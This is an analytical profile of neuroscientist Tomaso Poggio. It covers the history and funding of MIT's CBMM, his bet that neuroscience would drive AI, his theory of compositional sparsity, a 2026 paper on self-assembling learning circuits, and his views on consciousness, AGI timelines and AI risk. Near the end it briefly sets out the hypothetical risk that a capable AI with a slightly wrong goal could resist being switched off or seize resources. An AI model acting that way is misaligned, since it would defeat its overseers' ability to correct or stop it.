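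NSF decides after five years whether to renew a center, and not every center is renewed, Phil Regalia of NSF said at CBMM's tenth-anniversary meeting in October 2023 (CBMM, 2023). NSF did renew CBMM, in about 2018 by that schedule. A copy of the award record on Grantome, a database of research grants, lists a total of $40,359,625 for the ten years to August 31, 2023, about $15.4 million more than the original award. The copy is undated, so NSF may have added money later.

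James DiCarlo, an MIT neuroscientist who studies vision, later joined Poggio as co-director, though the exact date is unclear. He still listed himself as an investigator at the center in his spring 2021 slides, *A Quest to understand the neural mechanisms of human visual intelligence*. He had the new title by November 4, 2022, when he gave the talk *What would it mean to understand intelligence?* (DiCarlo, 2022) at an event where Poggio also spoke.

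### The bet, and the case for it

At that event, Poggio (2022), in *CBMM history and future*, said the founders had bet that understanding the brain is important in itself and is also a path to AI. He sees no gamble in the claim about science, because he considers intelligence the most important open problem. The claim about AI is a gamble, because someone who only wants intelligent machines could build them without studying the brain first, and perhaps use them later to find out how the brain works.

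Poggio argued for starting with the brain on the grounds that two of the most important algorithms in AI had come from neuroscience: deep learning, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. As examples of what they had made possible, he cited Mobileye's vision systems for cars, which Tesla used early on, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat professional players at the board game Go. In CBMM's *Engineering Intelligence*, he called it "a good bet" that one of the next breakthroughs would also come from neuroscience.

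The history is broadly right. Convolutional networks, the deep networks long used for images, go back to Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex, as HMAX does. Reinforcement learning owes at least as much to psychologists' experiments on animal learning as to neuroscience. Poggio got support at the anniversary meeting from Geoffrey Hinton, with whom he had long argued. They were on a panel with Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, which Poggio chaired, according to CBMM (2023). In a transcript posted by Rose-Hulman, an engineering college in Indiana, Hinton says that neuroscience has had a "huge impact on AI". He argues that without the example of brains, nobody would have found it plausible that big networks of simple units could learn complicated things by changing the strengths of their connections.

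But this debt is for a general idea about connections, which is much less than the detailed understanding of the brain that CBMM set out to get. It is also a bit awkward for Poggio to count the success of such networks as a success for neuroscience after his "Non-Neural-Networks" jibe of 1989.

### Mobileye and DeepMind

Poggio also had close ties to both companies he used as examples. CBMM's biography of Poggio lists Amnon Shashua, who founded Mobileye with Ziv Aviram, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, among his former doctoral students and postdocs. Hassabis's time at MIT was short. He earned his doctorate at University College London (UCL), and Academia Europaea's *Demis Hassabis* lists a single fellowship in 2009–2010, held jointly at UCL, MIT's McGovern Institute and Harvard.

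Mobileye's shareholders re-elected Poggio as a director in June 2017, as Mobileye's *Form 6-K* (2017) records, at the meeting where they also approved plans for the company after its pending takeover. The buyer was Intel, according to Globes' *Mobileye shareholders approve Intel acquisition* (2017). The McGovern Institute lists DeepMind and Orcam, another company associated with Shashua, among those that Poggio was involved in starting or investing in. So he has helped to start, fund or direct three of CBMM's nine original industrial partners. Shashua, in turn, was among the key personnel in the center's proposal to NSF, and DeepMind's Hassabis advised the center for about ten years.

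Poggio drew his examples from companies he knew from the inside, so they are not a fair sample of what has worked in AI. That doesn't make them false, and AlphaGo did combine deep networks with reinforcement learning.

They are also weaker examples of the bet than he suggested. When the center applied to NSF, its abstract grouped Mobileye with Watson, IBM's *Jeopardy!* program, and Apple's assistant Siri, as technologies that were impressive "yet still confined to a single domain or task", a limit the center hoped to go beyond. In the 2022 talk, Poggio named DeepMind as a company following the other strategy, of engineering first and the brain later. CBMM's *Demis Hassabis* calls DeepMind "neuroscience-inspired". Both descriptions may be accurate for different years. Google bought the company in January 2014, four months after CBMM's award, after which DeepMind had far more money for engineering.

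A better test would be to ask where the biggest recent advances in AI came from, whoever made them. Poggio did this in the same talk, and the answer counted against his view.

### What Poggio conceded in 2022

Poggio said that several of the success stories of the previous four years did not really have their roots in neuroscience. He meant mainly transformers, the network design behind today's language models, which could already write sentences and programs. Transformers use neural networks, which were distantly inspired by the brain, but the transformer design itself did not come directly from neuroscience. CBMM's advisers, including Hassabis, had discussed this about two years earlier and concluded that engineering alone was more likely to succeed than it had seemed a decade before. "However, 50% is still pretty good," Poggio said, apparently meaning the odds that AI would still need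 neuroscience. Hassabis advised going "all in" on the brain.

Poggio gave several reasons for following it:

- The science is worth doing anyway.
- Companies were putting many billions of dollars into engineering. Someone with only one billion should be contrarian and invest where Google and Microsoft do not.
- Engineering might hit a wall, and neuroscience might then offer a way past it.
- There are infinitely many possible kinds of intelligence, so engineers are very unlikely to arrive at the human kind by chance.
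- To connect brains to computers, people will need to know "where to put the plugs".

The investment argument is better than it may sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies spend $200 billion a year on engineering and everyone else spends $1 billion on brain-based AI. Another billion would increase engineering spending by 0.5% but double spending on brain-based AI. The brain-based approach could be much less likely to succeed and still be the better use of that billion.

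However, a second route to intelligent machines is worth much less once the first has succeeded, unless it leads to machines that can do something the others can't. So the argument depends on engineering reaching a limit or on human-like intelligence being valuable for its own sake.

AI has not hit a wall so far. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a transformer, less than four weeks after the talk. Since then companies have greatly improved such models with more data, computing power and reinforcement learning, and by late 2026 the models can do long stretches of skilled work alone and prove new theorems. Poggio can fairly say that reinforcement learning, one of his two examples, has become more important. But it is decades older than CBMM, and the bet was about the *next* breakthroughs. So far, the bet has mostly failed as a prediction about how AI would advance.

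His claim about human-like intelligence has held up better. Brain-Score, a platform at MIT, compares artificial networks with recordings from primate brains and with behaviour. A 2024 competition to find weaknesses in its models revealed significant gaps in how well they capture the ventral stream, according to the MIT Quest for Intelligence's *Report to the President year ended June 30, 2025* (2025). Its *Report to the President year ended June 30, 2024* (2024) describes experiments in which standard networks could not match people at working out the three-dimensional shape of unfamiliar objects. A type of network with three-dimensional structure built in came closest. These results show that engineered systems can be very capable without seeing as people do, but they leave open whether seeing as people do would make AI better.

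Meanwhile, AI has become very useful to neuroscience. MIT researchers found that they could use the internal representations of language models to predict human brain responses, accurately enough to choose sentences that drive or suppress activity in the brain's language areas. Others found that people tend to take longer on problems that a reasoning model "thinks" about for longer. Building the machine first and then using it to study the brain is the strategy that Poggio had contrasted with his own.

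### What the center produced

Dan Huttenlocher, dean of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing, said that CBMM's investigators had published nearly 1,000 papers by the time of the anniversary meeting. He also credited the center with inspiring an undergraduate major in computation and cognition. He recalled that MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had brought the same fields together in the 1980s, but thought such work had since become less central to each field. He called CBMM a "bold move" to bring it back.

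Members of the center tend to talk about people first. In the 2025 video, DiCarlo calls the summer course perhaps the center's most important legacy, and Josh McDermott says that students learned about influential ideas there before almost everyone else. Samuel Gershman, who works on computational models of the mind, praises Poggio for not imposing his strong views on the other researchers. Kreiman says Poggio was the main originator of the proposal to NSF.

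NSF was pleased too. Regalia said that if the foundation had played any part in making the center's successor possible, it considered the money "very well spent". He also mentioned "some minor course corrections" in the early years but did not say what they were.

All of these people worked for the center, hosted it or paid for it, and they were speaking at a celebration or in a tribute. No independent evaluation of CBMM seems to be public. The closest substitute is NSF's decision to renew the grant after five years, when it could have ended it. The renewal is decent evidence that the research was good by academic standards, but it is little help in judging the bet on AI. No one in the anniversary's welcoming speeches or the video names a widely used AI method that came out of the center. Expecting such a method would be harsh for most academic centers, but it is an appropriate standard for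 Poggio's bet.

CBMM's ten most recent memos run to July 2025. Judging by their titles, nine are about the theory of machine learning and one is about how a brain might learn. Memos are only a small share of what the center published, but it looks as if Poggio's own part of the center had moved from using the brain to build better AI to explaining the AI that engineers had already built.

### How it ended

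The NSF award covered ten years, to August 2023, and no-cost extensions then let the center spend what was left without receiving new money. The funding ended on August 31, 2025, according to the MIT Quest for Intelligence, which has taken over part of the center's work.

MIT announced the Quest in 2018 as a campus-wide program to understand intelligence in brains and machines, and later made it part of the Schwarzman College. DiCarlo became its director in January 2021. In its annual report for that year, MIT (2021) also called the Quest "a bet" and listed a $10 million research gift from David Siegel. The program is now named for his family. CBMM moved into the Quest administratively before the center's grant ended.

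The MIT Quest for Intelligence (2025) announced in June 2025 that donors were keeping the summer course going, and that year's session ran from August 3 to August 24. CBMM's teaching materials remain online. Its January workshop on quantitative methods and its summer internships for undergraduates were in their thirteenth year when the grant was running out, and the center's leaders were working with the Quest to preserve them.

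The research now continues in "Missions", long-term projects that each cover one domain of intelligence. Tenenbaum leads the Mission on how children learn, with Laura Schulz and Rebecca Saxe, who were part of the original proposal on infants. Other Missions cover language, perception and physical interaction with the world. The Quest ended a Mission on collective intelligence in December 2024, and in spring 2025 it was still considering one on social intelligence, one of CBMM's four founding themes.

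The federally funded partnership between universities is gone. The researchers named in the Quest's 2025 report are nearly all at MIT, and the Quest has to raise its own money. It spent $4.1 million in 2022–2023, while CBMM's first grant alone averaged $5 million a year. The Quest's shared "Platforms" are for testing models, running experiments on people and scaling up probabilistic programs, and none corresponds to the theory platform that Poggio led.

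## What are his honours, his present role and his views on AI?

Since the center closed, Poggio has remained the Eugene McDermott Professor in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences. He also belongs to the McGovern Institute and the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. His October 2026 paper lists a further affiliation with the Italian Institute of Technology in Genoa.

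The McGovern Institute correctly calls him a former director of CBMM, but some other MIT pages are out of date. CBMM's biography still lists him as co-director, and as a director of Mobileye, which the McGovern Institute lists as a former post. The Poggio Lab calls him director on a page that seems to date from the center's early days. In January 2026 a podcast host, reading from a website, also introduced him as director of CBMM and of the older center that CBMM had replaced.

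### Honours

| Year | Honour | Awarding body | What it recognizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Otto Hahn Medal | Max Planck Society | Work by young researchers at the society's institutes |
| 2003 | Gabor Award | International Neural Network Society | Engineering applications of neural networks |
| 2009 | Okawa Prize | Okawa Foundation | Computational neuroscience, and research on vision and learning in people and machines |
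| 2014 | Swartz Prize | Society for Neuroscience | Cumulative contributions to theoretical and computational neuroscience |
| 2017 | Azriel Rosenfeld Lifetime Achievement Award | IEEE, the engineers' association | A career in computer vision |
| 2020 | Ratio et Spes ("reason and hope") Award | Nicolaus Copernicus University and the Vatican's Ratzinger Foundation | Scientific work; Poggio was the first winner |
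| 2021 | Helmholtz Prize | International Conference on Computer Vision | A 2011 paper on HMDB, a collection of video clips for teaching computers to recognize human actions |
| 2022 | Kampé de Fériet Award | IPMU, a conference on uncertainty | Research on handling uncertain information |

Most of these prizes reward a body of work, but the Helmholtz Prize goes to a single paper with lasting influence. Poggio received it for a paper that is not among his best known. The Gabor Award is named after Dennis Gabor, whom Poggio had met as a student.

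He is also a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a founding fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and a foreign member of the Italian Academy of Sciences. Neither biography lists an award after 2022.

### Compositional sparsity

For most of his career, Poggio divided his attention about equally between brains and machines. He said in Brain Inspired's January 2026 podcast, *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio*, that he had leaned towards machines in the last five years or so because the need for a theory puzzled him. When he and Smale reviewed the theory of learning in about 2003, they had a good account of networks with one hidden layer and no reason to want more layers. But the visual cortex has many, and deep networks later did much better than shallow ones. Poggio thinks compositional sparsity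 explains why.

A function of *d* inputs is compositionally sparse if you can build it from simpler functions that each take only a few inputs, and if the number of simpler functions grows no faster than a polynomial in *d*. For example, you can find the largest of eight numbers by comparing them in pairs, then comparing the larger numbers in pairs until one is left, which takes seven comparisons of two numbers each.

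Suppose that all inputs run from 0 to 1, and that you know only that a function's first derivatives are limited in size, so its value can't jump. To know the function everywhere to within 0.1, you need its value at points roughly 0.1 apart along each input. That takes about 10 values for one input and 10⁸ for eight. A network that has to handle any such function of eight inputs therefore needs on the order of a hundred million units. But if the function is a binary tree of seven two-input functions, each of the seven needs about 100 units, so the whole tree needs about 700.

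In general, for an error ε and a function with *m* derivatives of limited size, the counts are about ε^(−d/m) for a generic function and (d − 1)·ε^(−2/m) for a binary tree. More smoothness lowers both counts, and with *m* = 2 they fall to 10,000 and 70. These are orders of magnitude that leave out the constants, and a deep network gets the smaller count only if its layers can follow the tree. The gap grows quickly with the number of inputs. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has about a thousand inputs, for which the generic count is 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Poggio likes to compare this with the number of protons in the universe, about 10⁸⁰.

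Poggio and Maia Fraser proposed in 2024 that the functions we care about have this structure because of computation itself, and *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) gives a proof. Any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the input, is compositionally sparse. This includes whatever ChatGPT does, since it runs on computers. To prove the general claim, one turns an efficient program into a circuit with a polynomial number of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT. Each gate takes only one or two inputs, so the circuit is already a sparse composition.

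The theorem explains why a deep network of manageable size can represent any practical task, but training may not find that network. Every efficient program is compositionally sparse, so we cannot use this property alone to determine which tasks are learnable. A modern cipher runs in a fraction of a second, so it is compositionally sparse, but its designers built it so that nobody could work it out from examples. A simpler example is parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A small tree can compute it, but knowing all the bits except one doesn't help you predict the answer. On long strings, a method that learns by small improvements therefore gets almost no information about which changes help.

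Poggio's second principle for this is genericity. In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) conjecture that the functions people want machines to learn have strong low-order parts, such as a noticeable linear trend. Partial information about the input then gives partial information about the answer, which can guide training, whereas parity offers no such guidance. They acknowledge that genericity is much less established than compositional sparsity, and for now it mostly describes what a learnable function would have to look like.

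Intermediate answers may also help, provided they are available. Poggio told Brain Inspired that if training supplied the correct output of every small function in the tree, each would be easy to learn. He thinks this is one reason transformers work. They learn to predict each next word of a book, which is far easier than learning to predict only the last one. Parity fits this idea, since a network that writes down a running answer after every bit only has to combine two bits at a time.

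### A network that builds its own learning circuit

Only the last layer of HMAX learned from correct answers, because Poggio did not believe that neurons could carry out backpropagation. He now says that he was in a sense right about the brain, but wrong to avoid the method in machine learning for that reason. What the brain does instead was still an open question, which he and five colleagues took up in a paper published in *PNAS* on October 9, 2026. An earlier version appeared as a CBMM memo in December 2024.

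Backpropagation sends errors backwards through weights that match the forward ones. Real synapses carry signals one way, so to use backpropagation a brain would need a second set of connections with the same strengths, matched neuron for neuron. Other researchers had shown that networks can learn with random backward weights, but their models still paired each backward neuron with a forward partner in advance. In *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*, Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2026) ask how the pairing could arise without being set in advance.

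Their network has an ascending stream of neurons, which turns an image into an answer, and a descending stream, which carries the error back. Connections within a stream make neurons fire. Connections between the streams only deliver signals that guide learning. All of these start out random, and the streams can differ in size. Each round of training goes like this:

1. The image passes up the ascending stream and produces an answer.
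2. The difference between this answer and the correct one enters the top of the descending stream and passes down it.
3. Cross-connections bring the error signal over to the ascending neurons.
4. Each ascending connection changes in proportion to the activity coming into it multiplied by the error signal at the neuron it feeds. Descending connections follow the same rule with the streams swapped.
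5. Each cross-connection changes in proportion to the activity at its two ends.
6. Every connection also weakens slightly.

The last two steps create order out of the random wiring. Suppose an ascending neuron and a descending neuron in the same layer have one connection running each way between them. If both connections learn at the same rate, learning always changes them by the same amount, so the difference between their strengths can only shrink as they weaken. At an illustrative weakening rate of 1% per round, a difference of 0.5 falls to 0.18 after 100 rounds and to 0.003 after 500.

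The network needs matching cross-connections, and the route down the descending stream must also agree with the route up the ascending one. Liao and colleagues prove that when both conditions hold closely enough, each ascending connection changes roughly as it would under backpropagation, except that a learned matrix rescales the step and the connection weakens a little. The matrix cannot turn the step against the gradient. They did not prove that the second condition comes about by itself. Agreement between the two routes usually improved in successful runs, but it got worse in a run with four hidden layers that they had picked to illustrate failure.

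The network was more accurate than ordinary backpropagation on six of seven image datasets, by 0.12 to 1.55 percentage points, and less accurate on the other by 0.05. On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, it got 51.9% right, against 50.4% for backpropagation and 47.9% for the method with random backward weights. When only the ascending connections could change, accuracy was about 40%, no better than a linear model. The network did best when the descending stream had about five to eight times as many connections as the ascending one. Feedback connections also greatly outnumber forward ones in parts of the visual system.

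These results are good evidence that a circuit can assemble itself and then learn, but not that it could replace backpropagation in engineering. The paper compares two ways of training small, simple networks, whereas larger networks designed for images and trained with backpropagation have scored above 95% on CIFAR-10 for years.

In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, a commentary for the same journal, Huh (2026) welcomes the approach but finds several gaps. The error signal doesn't depend on whether a forward neuron was active or silent, which works on standard images but may fail on harder tasks. Small mismatches add up as the error travels down through more layers. The network also finishes processing a still image before it starts learning from it, whereas the brain has to do both while the world keeps moving. Nobody has yet directly found cortical connections that deliver teaching signals without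 helping to make the neuron fire.

Physiologists can test the model's predictions. For instance, it predicts that all four kinds of connection change with experience, while the method with random backward weights needs only the forward ones to change. Feedback synapses in adult mice seem to be quite plastic, but that would fit many other models too. Poggio said in January that he did not know whether the model was correct.

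### Between Volta and Maxwell

Poggio compares AI today with electricity between 1800, when Alessandro Volta invented the battery, and 1864, when James Clerk Maxwell published his theory of electromagnetism. In between, people built motors and generators without really knowing what electricity was. He was already using the comparison in June 2023, in *Understanding AI* (Lupi, 2023), an interview for the magazine of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), an Italian research institute. He owns a faithful copy of Volta's battery, which he received with an honorary degree from the University of Pavia in 2000, the battery's bicentennial.

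Poggio hopes for principles of AI like the double helix, which explains how living things copy information but isn't a full theory of biology. He doesn't expect four equations like Maxwell's. He and Gabrieli argue that without such principles, AI's reliance on intuition and brute force is "likely unsustainable".

On the podcast, four days after that post, Poggio was less sure. He guessed that leading researchers at OpenAI would say they don't need theory, and admitted that he had no good argument that theory would matter as much for AI as it had for electricity. He partly regretted his habit of waiting for a theory before trying things out, and contrasted himself with Hinton, who is happy to do without one. He also said that AI systems might develop the theory themselves, and that people might not be able to understand it.

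The history of electricity can support either side. Maxwell's theory led to radio and radar, which is Poggio's best argument, but engineers had made a lot of progress before it. Compositional sparsity has so far mostly explained the success of things that engineers had already built. If it let someone build a machine that nobody would have arrived at by trial and error, the comparison with Maxwell would be much stronger.

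### Intelligence and consciousness

In *Riprodurre il nostro cervello per progredire* (2018), an interview in Italian with Il Messaggero, Poggio said that AI systems had at most the intelligence of a cat or a dog. By 2026 he was calling language models "certainly intelligent" by the standard of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Transformers and ChatGPT had surprised him more than the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. He thinks scientists can now learn about human intelligence by comparing it with other kinds, much as they learned about human genes from the genomes of flies and worms.

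He does not think that this makes AI conscious. The title of an interview on the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines site, *DeepMind CEO's Former Mentor*, gives his position as "AI is Intelligent, Not Conscious". On the podcast he speculated about a possible reason. Forecasting the weather further ahead requires exponentially more precise measurements, so no computer can do it efficiently, and perhaps consciousness is like that. He also suggested that the cortex, which handles language and mathematics, may be easier to simulate than older parts of the brain such as the basal ganglia, though he doubted that those would be impossible to simulate.

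The weather is a weak analogy here, because a computer can simulate realistic storms even though it cannot predict next month's. A conscious machine would only have to work in the relevant way, which chaos does not prevent. It would not have to predict what a particular brain will do next month.

Other researchers disagree with him. In a paper linked from the interview's page, the computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum argue that conscious AI is inevitable. They define a simple formal machine in which many processors compete to broadcast information to all the others, and claim that a machine built this way would be conscious. Dileep George of DeepMind, a neuroscientist quoted in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *I don’t think it will have the same concept of consciousness*, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be conscious because its model of the world will include a model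 of its own mind. Koch, Poggio's first doctoral student, agrees with Poggio, but for a different reason. He favours integrated information theory, according to which consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, so no program could make an ordinary digital computer conscious.

### When, and how dangerous?

About ten years ago, at a meeting in Puerto Rico, researchers guessed how long it would take to build something like AGI. Poggio recalls that the average was about 25 years and that he said 50. In January 2026 he said he would probably keep his estimate, which now leaves about 40 years, although he felt it might happen sooner. He pointed to self-driving cars, where developers have spent years on the last 1% of reliability and the cars still can't drive everywhere a person can.

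That is a fair warning about machines that have to work safely in traffic, but it is less convincing for research and programming, where people can check the work and throw out the failures, and where AI has advanced fastest. Poggio also said that progress had been faster than he expected. That gives him a reason to bring the date forward, but he has barely done so.

In 2018 he told Il Messaggero that Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings about AI were "un po' assurdo", a bit absurd, because nuclear weapons and global warming threatened human survival much more, and sooner. In 2023 he told Lupi that he saw no real existential risk, in the sense of an "evil computer" that wants to dominate humanity. He worried more that AI would spread misinformation and water down human knowledge, and suggested browsers that show only certified news.

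A month before that interview, Hinton and Poggio's former postdoc Hassabis had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The serious version of their worry is that a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal, even without being evil, could resist being switched off or take resources that people need, because that helps it reach the goal. Poggio's answer does not address this argument. In these interviews he says little about how an AI catastrophe might happen, or about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

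In January Poggio said there was no point in betting that a superintelligence would take over within three to five years, and that it was better to bet on a long period of working together with machines. He had just brought up Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because the consequences of wrongly disbelieving would be so severe. His bet makes sense for a theorist choosing what to work on, because theorems will not matter much if machines take over in 2029. But for everyone else, Pascal's reasoning supports preparing for a takeover, because being unprepared for one would do much more harm than preparing unnecessarily.

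*Cervelli menti algoritmi*, his popular book with the journalist Marco Magrini, came out in Italy in 2023. The Book Company lists the English edition, *brains minds machines*, for release by MIT Press on September 1, 2026. The contents listed by the bookseller preigu include a chapter called "Humans are More Dangerous than Robots".

### Jobs, regulation and schools

Poggio welcomed Europe's first steps towards regulating AI in 2023, though he said he did not know the details. He liked the idea that a hospital's AI system could keep learning as long as a physician supervised it, and thought the same arrangement in fields such as writing would be a natural way to keep many people from losing their jobs. Human supervision might protect the quality of the work, but not necessarily the jobs. If one editor can check what ten writers used to produce, a publisher can lay off most of the writers and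 still have a person check all the work.

He firmly opposes stopping research. In 2018 he said that AI's ethical problems were no different from those of genetic engineering, and that nearly all such technologies can do much more good than harm. But genetic engineers did stop some research in 1974, after leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The halt lasted until participants at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the following year, and the field did very well afterwards.

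By 2026 his main worry was AI and education. He told Brain Inspired that this worried him "even more" than climate change, because the technology was changing too fast for anyone to work out how to teach with it. His emphasis had changed since 2018, though he was talking then about human survival rather than culture. He thinks schools can't forbid ChatGPT and should encourage children to use it while making sure they still learn basic mathematics, though he did not claim to know how to do both.
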